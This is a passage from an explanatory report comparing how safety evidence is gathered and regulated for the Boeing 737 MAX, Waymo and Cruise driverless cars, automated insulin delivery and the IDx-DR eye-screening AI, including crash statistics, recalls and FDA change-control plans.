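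On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had a false angle-of-attack reading just after take-off. The crew switched off the electric motor, as the directive required, but by then the aircraft was flying very fast with its nose trimmed down. The force of the air on the tailplane made the backup hand wheel extremely hard to turn. The crew restored electric power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. The NTSB commented that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. This criticism may be fair, but a design that relies on pilots should remain safe when an ordinary crew performs poorly.

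The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019.

### Changes since the crashes

The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the problems to fix. In the revised design, MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and a pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required simulator training, and it allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020.

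In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law penalises managers who interfere with them. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating decisions about critical new features.

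In 2001 a working group of regulators and manufacturers proposed updating the US rule on system safety. The panel complained in 2019 that the FAA's delay still allowed applicants to use "geriatric guidance", and the FAA did not adopt its new rule until 2024.

An expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's managers and workers viewed the company's safety culture differently. It found that managers could still retaliate against employees who did FAA work, and that human-factors specialists had too little influence on design. Existing MAX aircraft are due to receive an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data, but Congress tied the deadline to the approval of a later model, the MAX 10.

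Investigations are often slow. Ethiopia took more than three and a half years to publish its final report on Flight 302. IATA was still warning in 2026 that delayed investigations hold back safety improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

### Bad rules or bad practice

Some people see the MAX as evidence that certification itself failed. The FAA and Boeing followed the rule for modifying an existing aircraft, which let them concentrate on what had changed. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, so nobody had to reassess them, even though MCAS had made a false reading far more dangerous. The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds also came from FAA guidance. The panel warned that complying with every applicable regulation does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe.

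Others argue that the certification process would have worked if people had followed it properly. Boeing itself instructed engineers to remove a hazard or design protection against it before relying on pilots. The panel found many instances where Boeing's process did not meet the objectives of ARP4754A, the development standard Boeing had chosen. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

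Boeing might well have reached the same classification even if it had updated its safety assessment for the 2.5-degree limit and given the FAA every document. Under the four-second assumption, the tailplane would still have moved only 1.1 degrees before the pilot responded.

A well-informed reviewer might have questioned the assumption, though. The panel believed that if the FAA's specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the tailplane could overpower the pilot's other pitch control. The rules contained a bad assumption, and the way Boeing and the FAA applied them kept that assumption from the people best placed to notice it. The evidence therefore supports changing both the rules and how they are applied, as Congress did.

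### Failures that have not happened yet

Qantas 72 and the MAX crashes exposed design assumptions that engineers had not tested well enough. One accident can disprove an assumption such as "the computers will reject a false value" or "the pilot will respond within four seconds", but it cannot show how many other false assumptions remain.

The Good-Turing method gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next failure will have a cause investigators have not seen before. If they had studied 20 serious automation failures, and 15 of those had causes that appeared only once, the estimate would be 15 divided by 20, or 75%. This assumes that the aircraft and the way airlines use them stay much the same, and it does not predict when the next failure will occur.

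Airlines could have counted angle-of-attack sensor failures on older 737s, as regulators count engine shutdowns, to help estimate how often MCAS would receive a false reading. But the older aircraft had no MCAS, so their crews' safe landings were not evidence that pilots could handle the same failure on a MAX.

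## The safety record of driverless cars

Serious airliner accidents are so rare that even two crashes were too few to show statistically that the 737 MAX was unsafe. Cars crash far more often, so researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers by counting crashes. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the longest record. Its cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and they use neural networks to help recognise other road users and predict their movements. Waymo's record is therefore also the largest public operating record of learned components controlling a vehicle.

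Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026: 92 million around Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company says little about the size of its fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for each city, which add up to a little over 3,600 cars in 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September 2026. Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California that month, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

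Waymo's rivals have shorter records or publish less. Baidu said in November 2025 that its Apollo Go cars, which operate mainly in China, had covered more than 140 million driverless kilometres (87 million miles). Its fleet had passed 1,000 cars in May 2025. Amazon's Zoox had only about 50 vehicles in late 2025. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, could get mileage only for Waymo when it wanted to calculate crash rates for driverless cars, according to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

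### Building a human benchmark

The main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025) by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo has since applied the same method to newer data.

Kusano and colleagues took Waymo's crash data from the reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. They calculated the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They included only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo's cars used, which excluded freeways.

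The benchmark for human drivers counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Over the 3.2 trillion miles driven that year, that is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet usually contributes only one vehicle to a crash, so comparing its rate with the figure for crashes would make it look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

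Police never hear about an estimated 32% of crashes with injuries, so Kusano and colleagues raised the human injury rate to compensate. They did not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments. They also weighted the human rate by how much Waymo drives in each part of a city, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

Over the 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo also reported 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. There were 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, but the number was so small that the confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%.

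By June 2026 the record was nearly five times as long. These are the main types of injury crash in it:

| Type of crash with any injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
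| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

In total, Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023, a reduction of 82%. Accounting only for chance, the true reduction would be between roughly 79% and 85%. Waymo's cars were in three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. The same calculation puts that reduction between 85% and 99%, a much narrower range than in the 2025 paper.

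Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, the type where it improved least on human drivers, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS paper (Teoh et al., 2026), found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

### Checking the company's figures

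One objection is that Waymo employees wrote the paper and chose its methods. Peer reviewers can check whether a method is reasonable, but they rarely rebuild the data. Waymo replies that it publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. The law also requires Waymo to report the crashes.

The IIHS study is a better answer because its researchers used a different method. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that 22% were serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. If the researchers had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate would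 still have been 37% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026), which is almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The results varied by city. Collision Repair Mag reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin. The Austin figure means very little, because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance. In San Francisco, Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes, but IIHS counted minor crashes as well, and Waymo's weighting raises the human benchmark in dangerous districts. These differences in method may explain much of the gap between the two San Francisco figures.

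IIHS still relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote themselves. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the same kind of descriptions and compared the results with the tick-box part of each report. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way, apparently because it relied on the company's account. Of the crashes in which the form named a police agency, 46% did not look reportable from the description. Human readers may be less easily misled, but they also lack any facts that the company left out of the description.

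### Under-reporting, empty cars and easy roads

The correction for unreported human crashes makes Waymo look better. Without it, the human injury rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The true correction may vary by city because the 32% figure is a national estimate.

A less familiar problem is that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, according to Hubbard, while a human-driven car always contains someone who can be hurt. Jang looked at 167 of the more severe driverless crashes and found injuries in 44% of those with a passenger in the automated car and 14% of those without. These figures suggest that Waymo's injury rate might have been about 1.6 times as high if every car had carried a passenger. That would still be 72% below the human benchmark, or 59% below it if the correction for under-reporting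 were also removed.

Waymo's best reply is that airbag deployments are also down 82%, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. The rough calculation above and the airbag figures both suggest a real improvement, though perhaps one smaller than 82%.

The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow. It also does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher at night. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to Waymo's reliance on roads mapped in advance. Waymo accepts most of these limits and says that it needs better data on when and where people drive. The results are good evidence of how the cars perform on city streets in warm places, but not of how they would perform on icy roads.

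Like RAND's benchmark, Waymo's includes drunk and exhausted drivers, which is right for estimating what would happen if its cars replaced typical traffic. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles to compare Waymo with drivers of the newest cars. This is a harder test because new cars have better safety equipment, though their drivers can still be drunk. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers.

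### Too few miles for deaths

Waymo has now driven almost exactly 275 million miles, the distance RAND calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. But people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another vehicle hit him.

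The Waymo cars do not seem to have caused either death, but the statistics for human drivers also include people who were not at fault. At the national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths, and any number from one to six would be unremarkable. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if the company's software had replaced each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations included only mistakes that people had made. A driverless car might kill someone in a way that no human driver would, as nearly happened in a San Francisco crash in 2023.

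### Cruise in San Francisco

In April 2023, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and then Waymo's main rival, reported that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared both companies with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and found that Cruise's crash rate was significantly higher and Waymo's was lower. Driverless car companies must report minor collisions that human drivers seldom report, so a comparison of all crashes depends heavily on the choice of human figures.

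On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran into her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over to get out of traffic. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles per hour, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

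In this case, staying still would have been much safer than pulling over. Cruise presumably made pulling over the standard response because it is sensible after most minor collisions.

Cruise employees met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, connection problems kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they were relying on the video to show it. Cruise also left it out of its first written report to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation.

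Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It estimated that without a correction, a similar collision with a serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven only about five million driverless miles by then, so even a perfect record would have been very weak evidence that the cars had no fault this rare. Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

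Withholding the information probably damaged trust more than the crash did. Regulators cannot watch millions of miles of driving, and every crash rate in this field is based on reports the companies write. If a company leaves out the worst part of its most serious crash, there is little reason to believe its reports of other crashes.

### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its left side while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the news and opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, the agency thought other cases were very likely.

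Waymo traced the problem to an update. Its cars already had a rule that they should avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Software dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users were going to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could conclude that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to be helpful. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) sets out what followed:

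- In October, engineers noticed that more cars were passing school buses and found the cause.
- On 30 October, the company decided to issue a correction outside its normal release schedule.
- Between 5 and 17 November, it updated all 3,067 affected cars.
- On 10 December, it formally filed a recall for the software it had already replaced.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and said that it had caused no collisions. But the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 cases by then, including one in which a student was still in the road. On 20 November, the district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children board and leave buses. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused and that another of its cars had passed a stopped bus after the correction (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). When questioned,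 Waymo cited its fivefold reduction in injury crashes. The Austin count had reached 23 by late January (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

At least one later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo says that an outside auditor found its remote assistance programme in line with industry best practice, but even if that is so, the programme did not prevent this error.

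The NTSB had opened its own investigation that month, and added another Austin case from 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began a formal review of 2,895 cars to determine whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported cases had happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

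Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of violations in the same school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. A fair comparison would need the number of times each kind of driver encountered a stopped bus. Waymo considered human violation rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not give them.

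The crash statistics could not have revealed this fault. Between mid-September and 17 November, the fleet drove about 18 million miles, which at Waymo's average rate would include about 12 injury crashes. If a car had hit a child at a bus stop, there would have been 13, a difference too small to notice. The average is a good guide to the number of injuries across the whole service, but it is of very little use for judging one rare situation or last month's software. Waymo's total mileage grew from just over 220 million at the end of March 2026 to 271 million at the end of June, so nearly a fifth of those miles had been driven in the previous three months.

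A comparison with human drivers can also leave out important questions about a crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. This is good evidence that the car reacted quickly, but it does not address whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school at that time of day, which NHTSA is also investigating.

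### Who gives permission

No federal agency in the United States approves a car's ability to drive itself. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and no standard covers the driving decisions of software. NHTSA can investigate a defect and order a recall, but it normally acts after the cars are on the road.

NHTSA learns about problems largely through its Standing General Order of 2021, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The agency relaxed some of the requirements in June 2025, and companies were still filing reports for August 2026. The order covers only crashes, so companies do not have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. It also does not require them to report the total distance their cars have driven, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.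 IIHS concluded that the federal system cannot keep up with a large expansion of driverless cars, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026).

States decide who may use their roads, and California comes closest to the staged approach that British regulators used for automatic landing. Its DMV issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for public use. The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Under rules the DMV proposed in April 2025, a company would have to test a car for 50,000 miles at each stage. By the 3/n bound, driving that far without a failure supports only the claim that the car fails at most once in about 17,000 miles. A test of that length, like the FAA's 100 practice landings,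 can reveal common problems but not rare ones.

Texas required much less when Waymo started there. State law also prevents local authorities from regulating driverless cars, so the Austin school district could only ask the company to stop. In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring operators of driverless cars to obtain state authorisation, which officials can suspend.

A planned UN regulation would extend the practice of approving driverless cars before use to many more countries. An expert group approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's forum on vehicle rules, which was due to vote in June. A new regulation takes at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so no manufacturer could hold an approval under it before 2027. The draft requires an authority to audit how the manufacturer manages safety, assess its safety case and test the car. The manufacturer must then monitor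 its cars in service and report problems. A parallel text has similar technical requirements for countries that use self-certification, such as the United States.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorisation before use. Its safety standard is that of careful and competent human drivers, which is harder to meet than an average that includes drunk drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. Withholding safety information from the authorities can be a crime, and the Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do. Most of these provisions had not taken effect by late 2026. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with permits for smaller passenger trials from spring 2026.

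### The safety case under UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. Developers who follow it write a safety case covering the vehicle, its software, its maintenance and the people who support it. US federal law does not require a safety case.

The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the developer must consider, and the developer must explain why any it leaves out do not matter. An independent assessor then checks whether the developer's argument is complete and the evidence supports it. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests, and two assessors might reasonably disagree about how much evidence is enough, so following the standard does not show that a car meets any fixed level of safety.

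UL 4600 also expects the developer to choose measurements that would show if a claim is false once the vehicle is in use. For school buses, the claim might be that the car stays still until the bus turns off its signals, and the measurement might be the number of violations per 1,000 stopped buses. A jump in this rate in September 2025 would have contradicted the claim even though nobody had been hurt, while an overall crash rate would not have revealed the problem.

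Waymo says its crash comparisons do not establish that a car is safe enough. It decides whether each version is safe enough before releasing it, using its own safety case, and treats the crash data as a later check. This approach seems right, but Waymo both sets the acceptance criteria and decides whether its software meets them, as it did for the August 2025 release, which passed.

### Mileage, approval and updates compared with aviation

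Aviation authorities can calculate failure rates for a whole industry, as they do with engine shutdowns. For driverless cars in the United States, the best mileage data comes from Waymo, which chose to publish it. Waymo deserves credit for this, but the companies with the worst records have the least reason to do the same. Requiring every operator to report monthly mileage by city and software version would be a fairly cheap improvement.

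An airliner needs certification before it carries passengers. The 737 MAX shows that certification can fail, but the FAA had grounds to demand Boeing's analysis of MCAS before the first passenger flight. By contrast, NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 for detailed information about how its cars behaved around school buses, after a school district had counted 20 violations.

The contrast with aviation is greatest for software updates. Waymo corrected 3,067 cars within 18 days of deciding to, while the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. The faster correction is better when a fault is dangerous. But the freedom to update quickly also let Waymo introduce the fault to most of its fleet within about a month, without showing anyone outside the company that the cars would still stop for school buses. A year after the correction, NHTSA was still trying to establish whether it had worked.

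Waymo has sometimes dealt with this uncertainty by narrowing the operating domain, as the FAA did with the Boeing 787. In spring 2026 the company found that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. Without a permanent fix, it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps for 3,791 cars, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). That summer it restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones at speed, according to an NHTSA recall notice. The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction, for a few hours on school days, until Waymo could show that its fix worked.

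## Clinical trials and controlled updates for medical devices

Comparisons between Waymo's cars and human drivers can be disputed partly because nobody assigns journeys between them at random, so analysts have to correct for every difference they know about. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new device or their usual treatment. The groups should then be similar even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a difference in outcomes too large to be luck probably comes from the device.

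An airline could randomise its flights too, but researchers would have almost no crashes to count. Many medical outcomes are much more common. A typical glucose sensor gives a person with diabetes 288 readings a day, and each one shows whether their glucose is at a safe level.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers the level of glucose in the blood. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years, and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid, much sooner. Too much can make a person confused or unconscious within hours. Automated insulin delivery takes over part of the work of choosing doses:

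1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes.
2. An algorithm predicts where the level is heading, allowing for insulin that is still taking effect.
3. A pump adjusts the flow of insulin, and the next readings show the result.

Control-IQ, made by the American company Tandem, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre. The pump stops delivering insulin if the prediction is below 70, and can give an extra dose, at most once an hour, if it is above 180. These limits matter because insulin takes an hour or more to have its full effect, and nobody can remove it once the pump has delivered it. For the same reason, users still have to tell the system when they eat.

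If the pump loses the sensor's signal for 20 minutes, it goes back to the steady rate that the user and doctor programmed. This is a good fallback because it is ordinary pump treatment, which doctors already understand. The fallback does not protect against a sensor that keeps sending a signal but reads too high, which could cause the pump to deliver too much insulin, much as a false angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS.

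The fallback also gets regular use. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* describes a trial of a different system, in which the automation was operational 90.2% of the time. The 36 adults were without it for more than two hours a day on average, so any serious weakness in the fallback would probably have shown up quickly.

Automated insulin dosing does not require machine learning. Engineers wrote Control-IQ's dosing rules. The system in the 36-adult trial used model predictive control, in which engineers write equations for how glucose responds to insulin and a computer searches for the doses with the best predicted glucose levels. Some newer products, such as the iLet pump, use rules written by engineers to adapt to each user's recent readings. Researchers at the University of Virginia have tested a neural network trained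 to imitate a written dosing algorithm, much as the ACAS Xu networks imitate a table, but only in a short trial. The larger trials of Control-IQ are therefore evidence about automation that follows rules written by engineers.

### Common outcomes and rare ones

In 2019 Brown and colleagues reported a six-month trial of Control-IQ with 168 people aged 14 or over. The comparison group had a pump and a sensor but no automation linking them. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, people using Control-IQ increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. The Control-IQ group also spent less time with low glucose, and all 168 participants completed the trial.

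Trials can be even smaller when the effect is large and each person tries both treatments. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* reports a gain of 15.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 22.2) among 26 people with type 2 diabetes on dialysis.

A trial with about a hundred participants provides very little evidence about emergencies. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* summarises a 13-week trial with 102 children aged two to six, of whom 68 used Control-IQ. By the end, those 68 spent 69.3% of their time with glucose in the target range, against 55.9% for the other 34. Chance could account for only about 5 points of that 13-point gap. But severe low glucose occurred in two children using Control-IQ and one in the comparison group, a rate of one in 34 for both. One child using Control-IQ also had ketoacidosis.

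If 3% of children normally had severe low glucose in 13 weeks and the system halved that, researchers would need about 1,500 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Like engine shutdowns in ETOPS, time in range is useful because it is common enough to measure and doctors have good reasons to connect it with the rarer harm. But it can miss a fault that occasionally delivers a dangerous dose without changing the average.

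Later data suggests that the average benefit lasts. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* covers more than 9,000 users and nearly a billion data points. Their time in range rose by more than 10 percentage points within two weeks and stayed up all year, and the median user kept the automation on 94% of the time. The study had no comparison group, and it left out people who gave up on the system because it required 12 consecutive months of use. The comparison group in the randomised trial did not improve over time, which makes this result more believable.

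The system seems to help most at night. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combines several trials and uses a narrower target range, 70 to 140 mg/dl. In the three trials that reported both periods, the gain was 14.7 points at night and 7.6 during the day. The daytime gain was probably smaller because meals and exercise make daytime glucose harder to predict.

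### A learned system that diagnoses eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can treat this condition, diabetic retinopathy, if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended.

IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, lets a family doctor's staff check patients for retinopathy. An assistant with four hours of training takes four pictures of the patient's retinas. One program checks that the pictures are clear enough. Several detectors, most of them neural networks, then look for signs such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, and a separate machine-learning model combines their outputs into a single result. No doctor has to look at the pictures. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over not already diagnosed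 with retinopathy. It was the first AI system the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis by itself.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) provided the main evidence on IDx-DR. The researchers enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites and could fully analyse 819. The trial tested accuracy and did not use random assignment. Everyone had both the IDx-DR check and a set of more detailed photographs, which specialists at an independent centre graded. Before the trial, the developers froze the software and discussed the thresholds with the FDA.

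| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of people with more than mild disease whom IDx-DR flagged | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity: share of the others whom it cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

To get enough cases, the researchers added people to the trial who were more likely to have the disease, much as a developer might add pictures of snowy runways. Half of the 198 people with more than mild disease came from this group. IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198, so about 4% of the people it cleared had more than mild disease. It found all 16 people with the most advanced form.

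The sensitivity result is a little weaker than it looks. The measured figure exceeded the 85% threshold, but the confidence interval extends below it, so the true sensitivity could be under 85%. Another 40 people had no completed specialist grading. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Abràmoff also founded the company that makes the system, although setting the thresholds in advance and using independent graders left less room for bias.

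An almost identical version had achieved a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to ordinary clinic staff taking the pictures, a less selective group of patients, and a stricter comparison. The specialists' photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina, so they could show damage outside the area IDx-DR examined. A developer relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3% of cases, but it missed 13%. Earlier studies had found that ophthalmologists examining eyes directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases, so the system could still be a substantial improvement.

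### IDx-DR after the trial

Later results depend heavily on how researchers define the disease and whom they count. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which three specialists graded pictures by two standards that defined a case needing referral differently. The same IDx-DR software had a sensitivity of 91% by one standard and 68% by the other.

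*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5% for severe disease. These figures exclude people whose images were missing or unreadable, and including them lowers both. In the original trial, the software rejected the images of 33 people, ten of whom had more than mild disease. Rejecting a poor image is the right response as long as the patient then sees a specialist.

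*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out that most evidence on AI eye screening concerns accuracy, and that few trials have measured what happens to patients. A correct referral saves someone's sight only if they go to the appointment and get treatment. The insulin trials measured patients' glucose, which is much closer to a health outcome than screening accuracy is.

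### Approving a plan for future changes

The IDx-DR trial tested one frozen version, so an update could weaken that evidence, just as it can weaken an operating record. The FDA traditionally judges a device at one point in time and generally requires another submission for later changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future updates when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those updates without another submission.

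The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** what will change, how often, how well the new version should perform, and whether every device will get the same update.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria, release it and inform users.
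- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

A plan can cover retraining on more data of the same kind, or making the software work with new equipment such as another model of scanner. It can sometimes cover improving performance for a particular group of patients within the approved population, but it cannot change the device's intended use. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which the software updates automatically, but suggests that manufacturers set limits on those updates.

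One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels in intensive care, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping any loss of sensitivity within a set limit. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original version detects 90% of episodes and the plan allows a loss of no more than 2 percentage points. If the new version also detects 90% in testing, the manufacturer needs about 600 episodes to be 95% confident that the true figure is above 88%. If the new version stays within the limit and clearly reduces false alarms, the manufacturer can release it, update the instructions and tell users.

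Suppose the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot advertise or release it as a predictor under the plan, because the plan has no method for testing predictions and doctors might treat patients who are still stable. The manufacturer has to make a new submission. The FDA would usually also require a new submission if a manufacturer made a planned change but departed from the agreed test method, for example by judging the results against a different reference standard.

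In the intensive care example, the manufacturer compares each new version with the original device. If it compared each version only with the one before, ten updates could each lower sensitivity by 2 points, taking it from 90% to 70% without failing the test.

This arrangement falls between an airliner's certification and Waymo's freedom to update its cars. The FDA reviews the tests in advance but does not check their results before release. A similar plan could have required Waymo to show that every new version still stopped for school buses, but only if someone had thought to include that test.

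### How manufacturers use the plans

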